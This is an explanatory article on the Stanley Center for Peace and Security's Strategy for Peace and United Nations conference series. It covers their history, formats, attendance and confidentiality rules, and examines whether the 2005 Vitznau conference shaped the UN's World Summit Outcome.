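# The Stanley Center's Strategy for Peace and United Nations Conferences

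## What are the Stanley Center's conferences, and how did they begin?

The Stanley Center for Peace and Security is a private foundation in Muscatine, Iowa. Since 1960 it has brought diplomats, government officials and policy experts together for off-the-record talks, where they can speak freely because their remarks won't be publicly attributed to them. Its best-known meetings belong to three numbered series. The Strategy for Peace Conference covers foreign policy, and the other two cover the United Nations, one dealing with the UN's longer-term future and the other with the business before it at the time. The center was called the Stanley Foundation until 2019, and almost all the conference reports carry that name.

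### The founders and their foundation

C. Maxwell (Max) and Elizabeth (Betty) Stanley set up the foundation in 1956. Max was an engineer with two companies in Muscatine, the engineering firm Stanley Consultants and a furniture maker that became HON Industries. According to the Stanley Center's *Local Commitment*, the family chose the town deliberately. Their sons David and Richard sat on the first board. When their daughter Jane Stephenson died in April 2026, the Stanley Center (2026) mourned her as the last link to that board.

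Stanley's interest in the UN came from world federalism, a movement that wanted to build up world law by amending the UN Charter and strengthening the UN. In 1947 he joined the group that became the United World Federalists. The Biographical Dictionary of Iowa's *Stanley, Claude Maxwell* lists him as its US president from 1954 to 1956 and from 1964 to 1966, and as world president from 1958 to 1965. So he started the foundation and its first two conference series while he held federalist office.

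Still, he had doubts about the federalist program. InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's website about advocacy groups, reports, citing a Stanley Center video, that Stanley did not think the world was ready for it and wanted a more active way to work on particular global problems. He also lost patience with the UN, complaining in his 1966 farewell to the federalists that "the U.N. has become impotent". Yet his foundation had started a conference series on the UN's future in 1965 and began another in 1970, and in 1972 he wrote a pamphlet for the foundation on how the UN might manage the environment. He seems to have objected to how the UN then worked rather than to the idea of such an organization.

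Joseph Wall gives the founder's motto as "Peace with freedom and justice" in *Max*, his review of Ros Jensen's biography of Stanley. The foundation still described its goal in nearly the same words in 1999, and the center now uses the phrase "peace with dignity, justice, and freedom".

The Stanley Center is a private operating foundation, which in the United States means a charity that spends its money mainly on running its own programs rather than on grants to others. Its staff pick the subjects and invite the guests, and it has an endowment. The center's *Our Approach* lists "the freedom and flexibility to change course" among the advantages of its status, and the center elsewhere adds a "long-term, independent perspective". In practice, it can hold meetings on a subject for ten years, or drop the subject, without first persuading an outside funder.

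The center is more independent of donors than of the founding family, which still helps run it. InfluenceWatch reports that Lynne Stanley, a granddaughter of the founders, became chair in 2021. Citing the center's tax return for that year, the site lists income of about $15.6 million and expenses of about $5.2 million. Nearly half the expenses went to staff, as one would expect of an organization that does its own work.

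Keith Porter, the center's president, told Radio Iowa in 2019 that the word "foundation" had been misleading, because people thought the organization just handed out grants. Twenty years earlier, the Stanley Foundation's *The United Nations and Civil Society* (1999) had already ended with a notice that the foundation "is not a grant-making institution".

### Three series and their dates

The last column below gives the latest edition on record, which may not be the last there was.

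| Series | Purpose | First edition | Latest on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy for Peace | Foreign policy, in separate roundtables that run at the same time | 1960 | 61st, early 2022 |
| United Nations of the Next Decade | The UN's longer-range future | 1965 | 42nd, 2007 |
| United Nations Issues | Items then on the UN's agenda | 1970, under another name | 46th, March 2015 |

The Strategy for Peace Conference began as the "Conference to Plan a Strategy for Peace". InfluenceWatch, citing the center's own history page, dates the first one to 1960, and SNAC's *Stanley foundation*, an entry in a shared catalogue of archives, dates the policy conferences from the same year. Counting back from edition numbers can give the wrong first year for two of the center's series. Most of the Strategy for Peace numbers fit 1960, including the 29th conference in 1988 and the 59th in 2018. But the 61st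 took place in 2022, which counts back to 1962, because only one edition, the 60th, was held from 2019 to 2021.

The fullest list of the conferences is the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Stanley Foundation Collected Records* (2007), which the archivist Anne Yoder compiled from material the foundation had mailed to the college since 1969. Its list of United Nations of the Next Decade conferences starts with the fourth, held in Quebec in 1969. If the conferences were annual, the first would have been in 1966, but InfluenceWatch reports 1965, so the foundation probably skipped a year early on.

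InfluenceWatch also reports that representatives of 114 countries attended that first conference, which is hard to believe because the series was built on small private meetings. The figure may instead describe the UN's 20th-anniversary session in San Francisco in mid-1965, when the UN had exactly 114 members. A first conference in California just after that session would be consistent with this explanation, but the Swarthmore list begins too late to show where the conference was held.

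The United Nations Issues Conference gives no such trouble with its numbers, only with its name. It began in 1970 as the Conference on Organization and Procedures of the United Nations, had become the Conference on United Nations Procedures by 1972, and appears as the United Nations Issues Conference from the 15th edition, in 1984. The foundation kept one run of numbers throughout. The 30th in 1999, the 37th in 2006 and the 46th in 2015 all count back to 1970. (Richard Stanley, opening the 30th, said the foundation had convened the series "for thirty years", which taken literally would make it 1969.)

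The conference series have met in different kinds of places. In the 2010s the Strategy for Peace Conference met near Washington, at the Airlie Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The UN Issues Conference stayed close to New York, where the ambassadors work, meeting at Arden House in Harriman in 1999 and in Tarrytown in 2013. From 1972 to 1985 the foundation held the Next Decade conference in the United States in even years and abroad in odd ones. That conference also met twice in communist countries, in Sinaia, Romania, in 1971 and in Brioni, Yugoslavia, in 1988. It could also last longer than the UN Issues Conference, which took a weekend in 1999, while the 2005 Next Decade conference in Vitznau, Switzerland, ran from June 17 to June 22.

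The foundation ran other meetings alongside these. The Swarthmore list includes its Vantage Conferences from 1973 to 1997, on subjects from nuclear-weapon-free zones to the Persian Gulf. In the mid-1990s, the foundation also held a set of meetings called the New American Global Dialogue, some with partners. A Stanley Foundation report from those years may therefore not belong to any of the three series.

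### How the subjects changed

The early Strategy for Peace reports are mostly about what the United States should do in a particular country or region. The three listed for 1988 cover bringing the Soviet Union into the world economy, Central America, and Indochina policy "for the next administration". In 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up, one roundtable discussed US policy toward a "post-Socialist USSR" and another discussed China.

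By the 2010s the topics were mostly global problems rather than individual countries. The Stanley Center's *55th Strategy for Peace Conference* (2014) lists roundtables on climate change, human protection and nuclear security, each meant to produce recommendations that the group could agree on. Two years later, according to the Stanley Foundation's *A Multistakeholder Governance Agenda* (2016), a group at the conference discussed how companies and civil society might share in international decisions with governments. The 2018 conference included a roundtable on what climate policy could do about disruptive economic, technological and social change. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, notes in *Circular Economy at the Stanley Foundation’s 59th Strategy for Peace Conference* (2018) that one of its staff attended.

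The Next Decade conference at first dealt with areas that had few international rules. It covered managing the oceans in 1972, at a meeting in South Egremont, Massachusetts, and outer space in 1978 and 1982. In 1989 the subject was the environment as "a global threat". After the Cold War the foundation turned to the use of force and its aftermath, with a conference on UN intervention in 1993 and two on rebuilding countries after conflict, in 2002 and 2003.

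The "next decade" conferences sometimes dealt with immediate concerns. The Stanley Foundation's *Toward “Larger Freedom”* (2005) describes one that opened days before the General Assembly was due to discuss the draft Outcome Document, the text for that September's summit of world leaders. The 42nd conference, held at St. Michaels, Maryland, in 2007, was about carrying out a counterterrorism strategy the UN already had. This series was meant to look ahead while the other UN series dealt with current business, but by then the difference was not always easy to see.

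UN Issues first dealt with how the UN works, as its original name suggests, and in 1986 and 1987 it covered the UN's budget crisis and the reforms that might end it. The 1999 conference shows how the foundation might choose a subject. Nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) wanted more access to UN meetings. The number with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council had grown from 377 in 1968 to 1,350 in 1998, and some governments were growing hostile. A subgroup of the General Assembly had tried to address the matter in 1997 but could not agree on its own mandate. Richard Stanley told the participants that the venue for dealing with the open questions was unclear, then gave them a weekend to work on proposals.

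Later conferences were more closely tied to the foundation's own programs. The 44th, in February 2013, was on Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists and other nonstate groups. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, provided a co-chair. The next two were about the Responsibility to Protect, the principle that a state must shield its people from genocide and other mass atrocities and that other countries should help, or act together if it fails. The foundation timed the 45th to precede a 2014 General Assembly dialogue on the subject. The Stanley Foundation's *The Responsibility to Protect in the Next Decade* (2015) lists what participants in the 46th, held in March 2015, wanted for the principle's second ten years, including a General Assembly resolution that would make it a formal agenda item.

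It is unclear whether the two UN series continued after that. Swarthmore's list has almost nothing from after 2007, so the lack of an entry for a 43rd Next Decade conference is weak evidence that the series ended, and in 2015 the foundation was still calling the UN Issues Conference "annual". *Our Approach* gives no sign of an upcoming conference in any of the three series, and the only numbered conference on that page is the 60th Strategy for Peace Conference, in a photo caption.

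### The 61st Strategy for Peace Conference

Unlike the earlier ones, the latest Strategy for Peace Conference on record was a series of events, held in early 2022, on racism within the peace and security field. The center planned it with Women of Color Advancing Peace, Security, and Conflict Transformation (WCAPS), a membership organization that it had partnered with in 2020. WCAPS members wrote discussion papers so that participants would start from some shared history.

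The Stanley Center's *Disrupting the History of Racism in Peace and Security* describes three events, one for each of the center's subjects. The climate event covered "just transition", the idea that workers and communities should get fair treatment as economies give up fossil fuels, and how race and economic inequality relate to it. For the nuclear event, the organizers chose the Pacific Northwest and considered visiting Hanford, a site in Washington State on what the center calls Native land, where plutonium was made for the first atomic weapons. They invited historians, sociologists, journalists, artists and students as well as nuclear experts. The third event was a roundtable on racism within the institutions meant to prevent mass violence.

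The center acknowledged that it, too, had "contributed to the perpetuation of this systemic racism". The organizers wrote this account themselves, and it mostly describes their aims. They hoped participants would take ideas back to their own fields, a looser goal than the agreed recommendations of 2014 and harder to check.

### The center's work in 2025 and 2026

The center now works on three subjects: climate change, nuclear weapons, and mass violence and atrocities. It wants to hold warming to 1.5°C, looks for ways to lower the risk that a state will use a nuclear weapon, and favors early measures against attacks on people because of their identity. Artificial intelligence has come up at the center's meetings, most fully at a 2019 workshop at UN headquarters, but it is not a separate subject of the center's work. The center also commissions research, creates fellowships and trains journalists.

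The center holds many of its meetings jointly with other organizations, without an edition number. On May 24 and 25, 2025, it held one with Climate Action Network International, a coalition of climate groups, at the Gamboa Rainforest Reserve in Panama. The subject was again just transition, on which governments had set up a work program under the UN climate treaty in 2022. The organizers wanted an informal conversation before the negotiations in Bonn that June and the decision on next steps due in November at COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil.

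The Stanley Center's *Making Just Transition Happen* (2025) sets out five proposals from the two days:

- a common set of principles or safeguards
- a place for just transition in countries' official climate plans
- recognition that policies for a just transition can receive climate finance
- a new global body, the Belém Action Mechanism, to coordinate the scattered efforts
- national arrangements that give workers and affected communities a say

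Participants disagreed about the new body. Some were enthusiastic because they thought the existing dialogues led to too little action. Others said the UN climate process already had too many bodies and it would be better to make the current ones work. Some also feared that negotiating principles would reopen the scope of the whole program only months before Belém. Most participants were hearing these ideas for the first time, and the organizers didn't ask anyone to take a position on them.

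## What happens at a session, who attends and what is published?

In the 2010s, the Strategy for Peace Conferences generally ran from a Wednesday to a Friday in October at the Airlie Center. Attendance was by invitation, and each guest joined one of three or four independent roundtables. In 2016 the roundtables covered climate change, mass atrocities, nuclear security and global governance. The Stanley Center's *57th Strategy for Peace Conference* (2016) also lists a keynote speech by Ibrahim Gambari, a former foreign minister of Nigeria.

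Each roundtable had an organizer from the foundation's staff, one or two chairs, and a rapporteur, who wrote the report. The chair and rapporteur often came from the same institution. At the 2014 nuclear roundtable, both worked on a Harvard project. In 2012, both came from a Washington think tank, according to the Stanley Foundation's *Assisting States to Prevent Atrocities* (2012). For its 2014 climate roundtable, the foundation used one of its own staff as rapporteur.

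A group usually discussed its subject in parts. The Stanley Foundation's *Advancing Transatlantic Linkages on Responsibility to Protect and Mass Atrocity Prevention* (2014) describes a roundtable of 30 officials, specialists and members of civil society. They started from draft and published papers, then discussed the UN's role, US policy, development aid and the 2011 intervention in Libya. Afterwards the rapporteur, organizer and chairs produced a policy dialogue brief, which is a short public report with the main findings, recommendations and a list of participants.

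### How the UN conferences differ

Participants in a UN conference all met as one group, chaired by the foundation's president. Richard Stanley chaired the conferences in Vitznau in 2005 and Tarrytown in 2006, and the foundation published his opening remarks in full. For Tarrytown, the foundation also prepared a discussion outline with questions about how governments might review the UN's management. The Stanley Foundation's *Ensuring a Well-Managed United Nations* (2006) records that Stanley asked participants to leave the substance of the review to "the official channels" and spend their two days on how to conduct it. Participants in a Strategy for Peace roundtable had no such negotiation to avoid and could make any recommendations they wanted.

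Stanley took positions while chairing. Before the Vitznau group had discussed the UN's Human Rights Commission, he told them it "cried out for dismantling". In the 2006 report, his own observations precede the rapporteur's account and endorse three principles for the review.

Both meetings took diplomats away from UN headquarters. The Stanley Foundation described the Next Decade format as informal roundtable sessions with plenty of time for private conversations and social events. A report can cover the sessions, but there is almost no record of the conversations over dinner, which the organizers considered part of the method. Participants could also use the extra time to change the program. At Vitznau, they were so unhappy with one section of the UN text before them that they set up their own drafting session to improve it.

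### The 2016 roundtable on multistakeholder governance

The 2016 roundtable on global governance began with two workshops that May, in New York and Washington, which the foundation held with two think tanks, the Stimson Center and New America. The subject was "multistakeholder" coalitions, in which companies, researchers and civil society groups work on a problem alongside governments. The running of the internet is a standard example. The Stanley Foundation's *Multistakeholder Coalitions* (2016) lists the workshops' questions, including when such coalitions work, who should belong to them and how to tell whether they have succeeded. The organizers planned a handbook for people building coalitions, and participants thought it should include a typology of coalitions, a toolkit and a study of the links between coalitions in different fields.

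Participants in the October roundtable took up the last of these. They discussed whether coalitions in fields such as human rights, internet freedom and climate change were converging on the same venues and problems, and whether they could help with the public's loss of trust in international institutions. Heather Hurlburt of New America was the chair and her colleague Chayenne Polimédio was the rapporteur. They had held the same roles in May, when each shared the job with someone else.

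The group discussed the People's Climate March of 2014, which brought grassroots groups together with large environmental organizations around a UN climate summit. Polimédio attributes its success to timing, money, careful preparation and the UN secretary-general's support. The roundtable participants also discussed who should convene a coalition. Their hypothesis, one of the more useful ideas in the brief, was that a neutral convener is probably best if the members are competing over the outcome, but if they already share a goal, it helps to have a convener who cares about the result.

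The summary at the front of the Stanley Foundation's brief has four main suggestions:

- develop a taxonomy of coalitions according to their purposes
- write case studies and look for techniques that others could copy
- create ways to hold governments and others to account for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals
- find better ways to share the guidebooks that already exist

Three of these are about studying coalitions or passing on what people already know. The taxonomy was also on the list in May, and five months later the group was still asking for it, although it did sketch a few categories, such as advocacy and consensus building. The brief ends with 18 points under "What We Know" and 13 for further exploration, though one of the 18 is that someone needs to determine what a legitimate coalition looks like.

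The brief doesn't specify who should do any of this or by when. It also doesn't attribute any view to a person or give the number of participants for and against it. For example, it reports that participants "agreed" that multistakeholder approaches are now a permanent part of global governance. Victoria Holt of the US State Department was the only serving government official on the list, so her agreement would have meant something different from a professor's, but readers can't tell whether she gave it.

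### Who attends

The figures below show how many people were at three of these meetings, based on the published lists. They exclude chairs and rapporteurs, and for 2016 they also exclude the foundation's organizers, observers and support staff.

| Affiliation | Vitznau, 2005 | Tarrytown, 2006 | Airlie roundtable, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National governments | 23 | 17 | 1 |
| UN, including the General Assembly president's office | 5 | 5 | 0 |
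| Universities and research institutes | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Nongovernmental organizations and charities | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Stanley Foundation | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unclear | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 26 | 15 |

The UN conferences were mostly for diplomats. Eleven of the 26 people listed at Tarrytown were permanent representatives, the ambassadors who head their countries' missions to the UN. The deputy secretary-general and the president of the General Assembly were also on the list, though the report gives the size of the group as 25. The Vitznau group included 17 permanent representatives based in New York and a few people from national capitals. The 2005 report gives the number of member states as 24, but its list has officials from 23, counting a former foreign secretary of Pakistan. The 24th may be Gabon, the home country of the Assembly's president, Jean Ping.

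Small and middle-sized countries were well represented. Barbados, Chile, Denmark and South Africa sent ambassadors to both meetings. But neither attendance list includes anyone from the governments of Russia, the United Kingdom, India, Germany or Brazil. France was missing in 2005 and China in 2006, so each meeting had only two of the Security Council's five permanent members. These absences matter because a compromise at the UN usually needs the large powers. The lists show only who came, so some governments may have been invited and declined.

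Neither UN conference had anyone from a company or the press. That is easy to defend for a discussion of UN management, but harder for the 2016 roundtable, which was about cooperation between governments, civil society and business. The only participant at the roundtable who might have come from a business was Alex Thier, founder of an organization called Triple Helix. Yet the brief has a good deal on how companies behave, including their "forum fatigue", or weariness with too many such meetings. It also proposes the role of the Global South as a topic for case studies, though no participant came from a government, university or research institute there.

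Some guests attended repeatedly. Eight of the 26 people at Tarrytown had been at Vitznau eight months earlier. Robert Orr of the UN and Mark Lagon of the US State Department, who were both at Tarrytown, attended the 2016 roundtable as academics. Edward Luck, a Columbia professor who went to both UN conferences, was on the foundation's advisory council by the time he attended the 2014 roundtable on atrocities. Inviting the same people probably helps them talk more freely, but it also means the host hears fewer new objections.

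The lists carry a note that participants "attended as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments or organizations". This allows an ambassador to suggest an idea without committing a country to it. The foundation did not always keep to this distinction. The Vitznau report counts participants by member state, and Richard Stanley told that meeting it was important to have "several representatives" of governments in capitals there. The ambassadors were surely invited because of their posts, even if they spoke as individuals.

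### Consensus without approval

The foundation wanted each Strategy for Peace roundtable to produce "group consensus recommendations". The phrase appears in the event pages for 2014 and 2016 and in the Stanley Center's *56th Strategy for Peace Conference* (2015). But the briefs carry a notice that participants "neither reviewed nor approved" the text, and that not every participant necessarily agrees with all of it. The 2006 UN conference also had a stated aim of generating consensus, but nobody in the group had approved its report.

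These can both be true, because a group can agree on something before anyone writes it down. The notice also lets the foundation publish without clearing every sentence with 30 people, some of whom would have to consult their governments, and it lets an official take part without seeming to have signed anything. A text that everyone had to approve would probably be blander too.

Readers must rely on the rapporteur, and in the briefs also on the organizer and chair, for the claim that the group agreed. The briefs do report disagreement. In 2012, for example, some participants thought the line between long-term and immediate measures against atrocities had blurred, while others wanted to keep it because aid workers still saw their jobs in those terms. The Stanley Foundation's brief gives both positions, but not how many people held each or whether the aid specialists took one side. "Participants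 agreed" is best read as meaning that the rapporteur heard no strong objection.

By 2025 the Stanley Center had become more cautious. In its summary of the Panama meeting, it told readers not to assume support for the proposals or opposition to them. It also reported that only some participants saw the proposals as a package.

### The off-the-record rule

The Vitznau report describes the discussions as "informal and off the record". Both UN reports still quote speakers directly without identifying them, including a participant at Tarrytown who said that "we sink or swim together".

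The Council of Councils, a network of policy institutes run by the US-based Council on Foreign Relations, has a similar but more detailed rule. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2026 Council of Councils Annual Conference* (2026), participants may repeat ideas from a meeting and attribute them to the network, but may not reveal any attendee's identity, country or affiliation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2014 Council of Councils Annual Conference* (2014) has nearly the same rule without the word "country". The addition makes sense because, in a network with one or two institutes per country, naming the country can identify the speaker.

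The Council publishes the speakers' names for each session, so outsiders can see who was due to speak about Iran or AI. The Stanley lists don't show who spoke on what. The Council also puts some sessions on the record, including a 2014 dinner speech by Jan Eliasson, then the UN's deputy secretary-general, who had been at Tarrytown as president of the General Assembly.

The main argument for confidentiality is that it lets participants speak candidly. Diplomats normally speak under instructions, and anything they say in public can become their country's position. In private they can try out a compromise and drop it if it fails. Participants in the 2012 roundtable similarly thought government agencies needed "safe spaces" to examine their own failures because they had little incentive to do so otherwise. Participants in the May 2016 workshops concluded that coalitions need time to build trust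 before their members can disagree productively. These claims are plausible, and the drafting session at Vitznau is consistent with the argument for confidentiality. But the evidence comes from people who had accepted invitations to closed meetings, and nobody has held the same meeting in public for comparison.

The foundation's own briefs contain some of the arguments against how it runs its conferences. Participants in May 2016 worried that coalitions leave out people with a stake in the result, and that outsiders often can't find out who is in charge or how decisions are made. In October the group added that whoever decides who may take part strongly affects whether others see a coalition as legitimate. The foundation makes that decision at its own conferences. The Stanley Center now says that it never sets agendas "unilaterally", but it still chooses which partners to set them with.

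A discussion group doesn't govern anything, so it arguably owes the public less of an explanation. That argument is fair for a seminar on types of coalitions, but weaker when the guests are ambassadors about to negotiate on the same subject and the host hopes to influence the result.

Defenders can also reply that the meetings are hardly secret, since the foundation often published the participants' names, the chair's remarks and a summary of the discussion. It also printed a group photograph from Vitznau with everyone identified. This material answers the charge of secrecy fairly well, and it made the counts above possible. It doesn't help much with checking a claim that "a majority" held some view, because a reader would have to ask each participant, and they had been promised that nobody would attribute their remarks to them. The center also doesn't always publish names, and its summary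 of the Panama meeting has no participant list.

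## Did the UN conferences affect what the UN decided?

The best period for testing this is 2004 to 2006, when governments were trying to reform the UN and the Stanley Foundation held meetings at nearly every stage. Several drafts of the governments' main decision survive, so we can compare what conference participants wanted with the text before and after they met. States adopted some of what participants wanted, but it is much harder to tell whether the conferences influenced those decisions.

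### The High-level Panel in 2004

In November 2003, after the Security Council split over the invasion of Iraq, Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change. Its 16 members were to assess the main dangers to international security and propose changes to the UN. The Stanley Foundation held six conferences for the panel in the first half of 2004, four of them with the United Nations Foundation, Ted Turner's charity for supporting the UN. The Stanley Foundation's *Capturing the 21st Century Security Agenda* (2004) records that the panel's research staff helped with the issues and format of those four.

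The 39th Next Decade conference met at Prouts Neck, Maine, in June 2004, when the panel was about to start drafting. Three panel members came, along with its research director, Stephen Stedman. The Stanley Foundation's *Updating the United Nations to Confront 21st Century Threats* (2004) lists five tests for using military force on which the group broadly agreed:

- the threat is serious
- the main purpose is to repel it
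- force is the last resort
- the force is proportionate
- acting is likely to succeed and won't cost more than doing nothing

That December, the panel recommended nearly the same five tests. It also proposed a second deputy secretary-general, a Security Council of 24 members and a commission to help countries recover from war. Participants in Maine had discussed versions of all three.

The foundation later wrote that many of the ideas it collected that year "wound up in the high-level panel's report". They did, but some had probably come from the panel. Gareth Evans, one of the three panel members at the Maine conference, had co-chaired the 2001 commission that proposed similar tests for humanitarian intervention. The conference report also credits the panel with a list of six types of threat, so its members were apparently trying out their own ideas on the group.

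Governments then took up only part of the panel's report. They created the Peacebuilding Commission in December 2005, but they didn't enlarge the Security Council or adopt the tests for using force. Several people in Maine had wanted to reconsider the Trusteeship Council, the idle UN body that once supervised territories on their way to independence, as a model for helping failing states. World leaders decided at the 2005 summit to abolish it, according to a summary by SARPN, a southern African research network on poverty.

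### Vitznau, June 2005

In March, the United Nations' *In larger freedom* (2005) set out Annan's own proposals. Jean Ping, the General Assembly's president, then wrote the draft Outcome Document, which became available on June 3. The Vitznau conference opened two weeks later, and Ping attended with nine of the ten facilitators he had appointed to help him negotiate the text. The conference was the foundation's fourth meeting on the reforms that year.

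Governments began informal consultations on the draft in New York on June 21, while the group was still in Vitznau, Switzerland. Richard Stanley wrote that messages were passing between Vitznau and the missions in New York about what countries would say in the consultations. He also claimed that the conference "contributed immediately to New York consultations".

All participants thought the draft was a good starting point, but many wanted it to be bolder. Several urged Ping to close the debate on paragraphs that governments already accepted, so that nobody could weaken them. They also feared that the quarrel over Security Council seats would spoil everything else.

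Almost everyone thought the section on management was the worst. One person said it read as if the drafters had listed what they ought to say and "then threw in the towel". The UN was recovering from scandals over corruption in its Oil-for-Food program in Iraq and sexual abuse by peacekeepers. Participants thought member states shared the blame for the management failures behind these scandals. They were especially critical of the Fifth Committee, where governments decide the UN's budget, because most ambassadors sent junior staff to it. Participants used the unplanned drafting session to try to repair this section. Proposals at the conference included a full management plan by the end of 2005, an outside review led by a distinguished former official, and a bargain in which the secretary-general would get more authority in return for more openness.

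### What states adopted

The UN General Assembly adopted the *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005) without a vote on September 16, 2005. The document committed states to a new Human Rights Council but left the council's design to later talks, which ended with resolution 60/251 in March 2006. The table compares these two decisions with the views at Vitznau and with the General Assembly's draft of June 8, 2005, the official version that participants were discussing.

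| What participants wanted | In the June 8 draft? | What states adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review of every state's human rights record | Yes | Universal periodic review | Matched |
| Election to the council by two-thirds of the Assembly | Yes | Election by a majority of all members | Missed |
| Council size: no agreed view | About the size of the old commission | 47 members | Nothing to match |
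| Council to become a principal UN organ, but not at once | Yes | A subsidiary body, with a review of its rank within five years | Partly matched |
| Responsibility to protect, with force only if peaceful means fail | Yes | Much the same | Matched |
| A clear definition of terrorism | In part, without the word "terrorism" | No definition | Missed |
| Stronger language on disarmament and nuclear weapons | In part | No section on disarmament | Missed, except on landmines |
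| Much tougher management reform | In part | Several reforms and reviews | Partly matched |

The Human Rights Council was to replace the Commission on Human Rights, where governments with bad human rights records had used their seats to deflect criticism. Most participants at Vitznau wanted the new body to review every state regularly. Annan had already proposed this, telling the commission earlier in 2005 that the council should be "a chamber of peer review", according to a United Nations press summary. The two-thirds vote also predated the conference, since Human Rights Watch (2005) had already described it as part of the draft.

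Participants agreed on a less familiar proposal that the council's own members should be among the first states reviewed. The June draft had nothing on this, but the 2006 resolution requires members to undergo review during their terms. Others may have thought of this fairly obvious safeguard independently. Participants had wanted it to work with the two-thirds vote to keep abusive governments out, but states settled for the lower threshold of 96 of the 191 members.

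Views on the council's size ranged from 20 members to every state in the UN. JURIST's *Human Rights Council draft resolution* (2006) gives 47 members in the text then under negotiation, slightly fewer than the commission's 53. The council could be a principal organ, like the Security Council, or a subsidiary body of the Assembly. The higher rank required amending the UN Charter, so most participants were willing to wait for it, though one warned that waiting would leave the council in obscurity "in our lifetimes". The New Zealand news site Scoop reported that the June draft already allowed for later promotion. According to CRIN, a children's rights network, a revised draft gave the Assembly five years to reconsider, and the UN General Assembly (2006) draft resolution of February 23 kept that deadline. In 2011 the Assembly left the council as a subsidiary body.

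Participants were mostly pleased with what was proposed on the responsibility to protect, but they wanted a stronger office for the UN's special adviser on preventing genocide, with a clearer mandate and more money. World leaders did much less than that, expressing only support for the adviser's mission.

Disarmament was the clearest failure. A conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had just collapsed, and one participant called the draft's section on disarmament "a script for eventual human annihilation". The group wanted leaders to reaffirm the treaty's goals and admit their disappointment with the talks. Leaders instead dropped the section. In July, the opening sentence of the security chapter mentioned the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but the version the UN General Assembly adopted mentions only "a whole range of threats". A call for more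 technical help to countries with landmines remained elsewhere in the document.

The management reforms were more substantial. Leaders backed an ethics office, stronger oversight and a review of old mandates (the tasks governments have given UN staff). They also asked for proposals on helping victims of sexual abuse by UN personnel, something participants had supported. But the June draft already included reviews of mandates, budget rules and the internal oversight office, so those can't be attributed to Vitznau.

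The development section shows the same problem. Participants were interested in new ways to pay for aid, including a French proposal for a levy on airline fuel. The final text mentions a contribution on airline tickets, but so did the June draft. Participants also wanted firmer timetables for aid. The June draft gave rich countries until 2009 to reach an interim target of 0.5 percent of national income, but by September the date had moved to 2010.

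### The drafts before and after Vitznau

A fairer test is to look for changes that participants wanted, that were missing on June 8 and that appeared soon afterwards. Ping (2005), in *Draft Outcome Document*, a version dated July 22, made at least seven such changes in its security chapter:

- It described attacks meant to kill or seriously injure civilians, in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government, as "an act of terrorism", and it promised a legal definition.
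- It asked the Security Council to streamline its counterterrorism bodies.
- It promised to monitor and enforce UN arms embargoes.
- It called for greater technical assistance to countries with landmines.
- It addressed shipments of radioactive material near small island states.
- It reaffirmed the "three pillars" of the NPT: disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.
- It promised "no impunity" for crimes by peacekeepers.

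Some of these are very close to the Stanley Foundation report. Participants had complained that the paragraph meant to define terrorism contained neither the word "terrorism" nor "definition", and by July the section had both. They had also suggested a sentence promising "absolutely no impunity" for serious misconduct. The rapporteur can't have copied the July text, because Stanley's remarks in the same report refer to Ping's next draft as still to come.

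This is the best evidence of influence, better than a simple count of matches. But the people at Vitznau were the negotiators. An ambassador who wanted arms embargoes in the text could say so in Switzerland and again in New York a few days later, and saying so in New York might have been enough. Prince Zeid of Jordan, who was at Vitznau, had written the UN's report on sexual abuse by peacekeepers that March. That work could have been the reason "no impunity" was in the draft, even without a conference. Christopher Hackett of Barbados, an island state with an obvious interest in radioactive cargo, was also at Vitznau and later presented a revised draft to the press, as UN News reported in *UN officials preview possible outcome of summit on development, UN reform*.

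Ping also heard from many other people. Governments held a further round of consultations on June 30. The Commission on Human Rights held its own in Geneva that month, and its chair sent a summary for the Assembly president, according to the United Nations (2005). On June 23 and 24 the Assembly held its first informal hearings with civil society and business, according to a United Nations press summary. The draft grew considerably between June and July, so almost any group with a long list of requests could have found some of them in the new version.

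Not every change went the way participants wanted. Many had asked for stronger language on terrorism, but the June draft's promise to endorse and carry out Annan's counterterrorism strategy became a promise to consider it. That draft also listed poverty, injustice and foreign occupation as possible contributors to terrorism. Some at Vitznau wanted to remove the list. The rapporteur thought this would be politically impractical, if not impossible, but the list was gone from the terrorism section by July.

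The conference probably helped with some of the smaller changes, if only by letting the drafters hear several complaints at once and try out wording. There is much less reason to think it changed the summit's main decisions. Most of the major items that succeeded were already in the draft, and two that participants badly wanted, on terrorism and disarmament, failed in the final negotiations.

Better evidence would clarify what happened between June 8 and July 22. An undated early-July version of Ping's *Draft outcome document of the high-level plenary meeting of the General Assembly*, the closest known draft to the conference, would show which changes came first. The UN General Assembly (2005) draft of August 5 would show which ones lasted. The most useful document would be whatever the drafting group at Vitznau wrote, because its distinctive wording in an official draft would be hard to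 explain without the conference. National statements from June 21 and 22 could show who was already asking for the same things. A memoir or interview in which a facilitator recalled changing a particular paragraph because of Vitznau would also be stronger evidence than Stanley's testimony, since he was the host and wrote before the next draft was out. Stanley himself was cautious about the larger claim, writing "I dare to believe" that the discussions were helping.

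### Tarrytown and the review of old mandates

The Outcome Document called for a review of all UN mandates more than five years old. There were thousands, many overlapping, and almost every mandate from a principal organ required staff to write reports. At the insistence of the main contributors, governments had approved only part of the 2006 budget and made the rest depend on progress by June with reforms that included this review.

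The February 2006 conference in Tarrytown was about how to conduct this review. Many developing countries suspected that it was a way to cut the UN's budget, or to move money from development to Western priorities such as terrorism. The group's answer was a set of three principles, which Stanley said had broad support:

- The aim is a UN that "delivers better, not less".
- Any savings stay in the same part of the budget.
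- The review goes in phases, with a tangible first step by June 2006.

The last of these seems to have changed the host's mind. Stanley opened the meeting by saying that governments could finish the review by midyear if they had enough political will, but he wrote in his observations afterwards that they could not.

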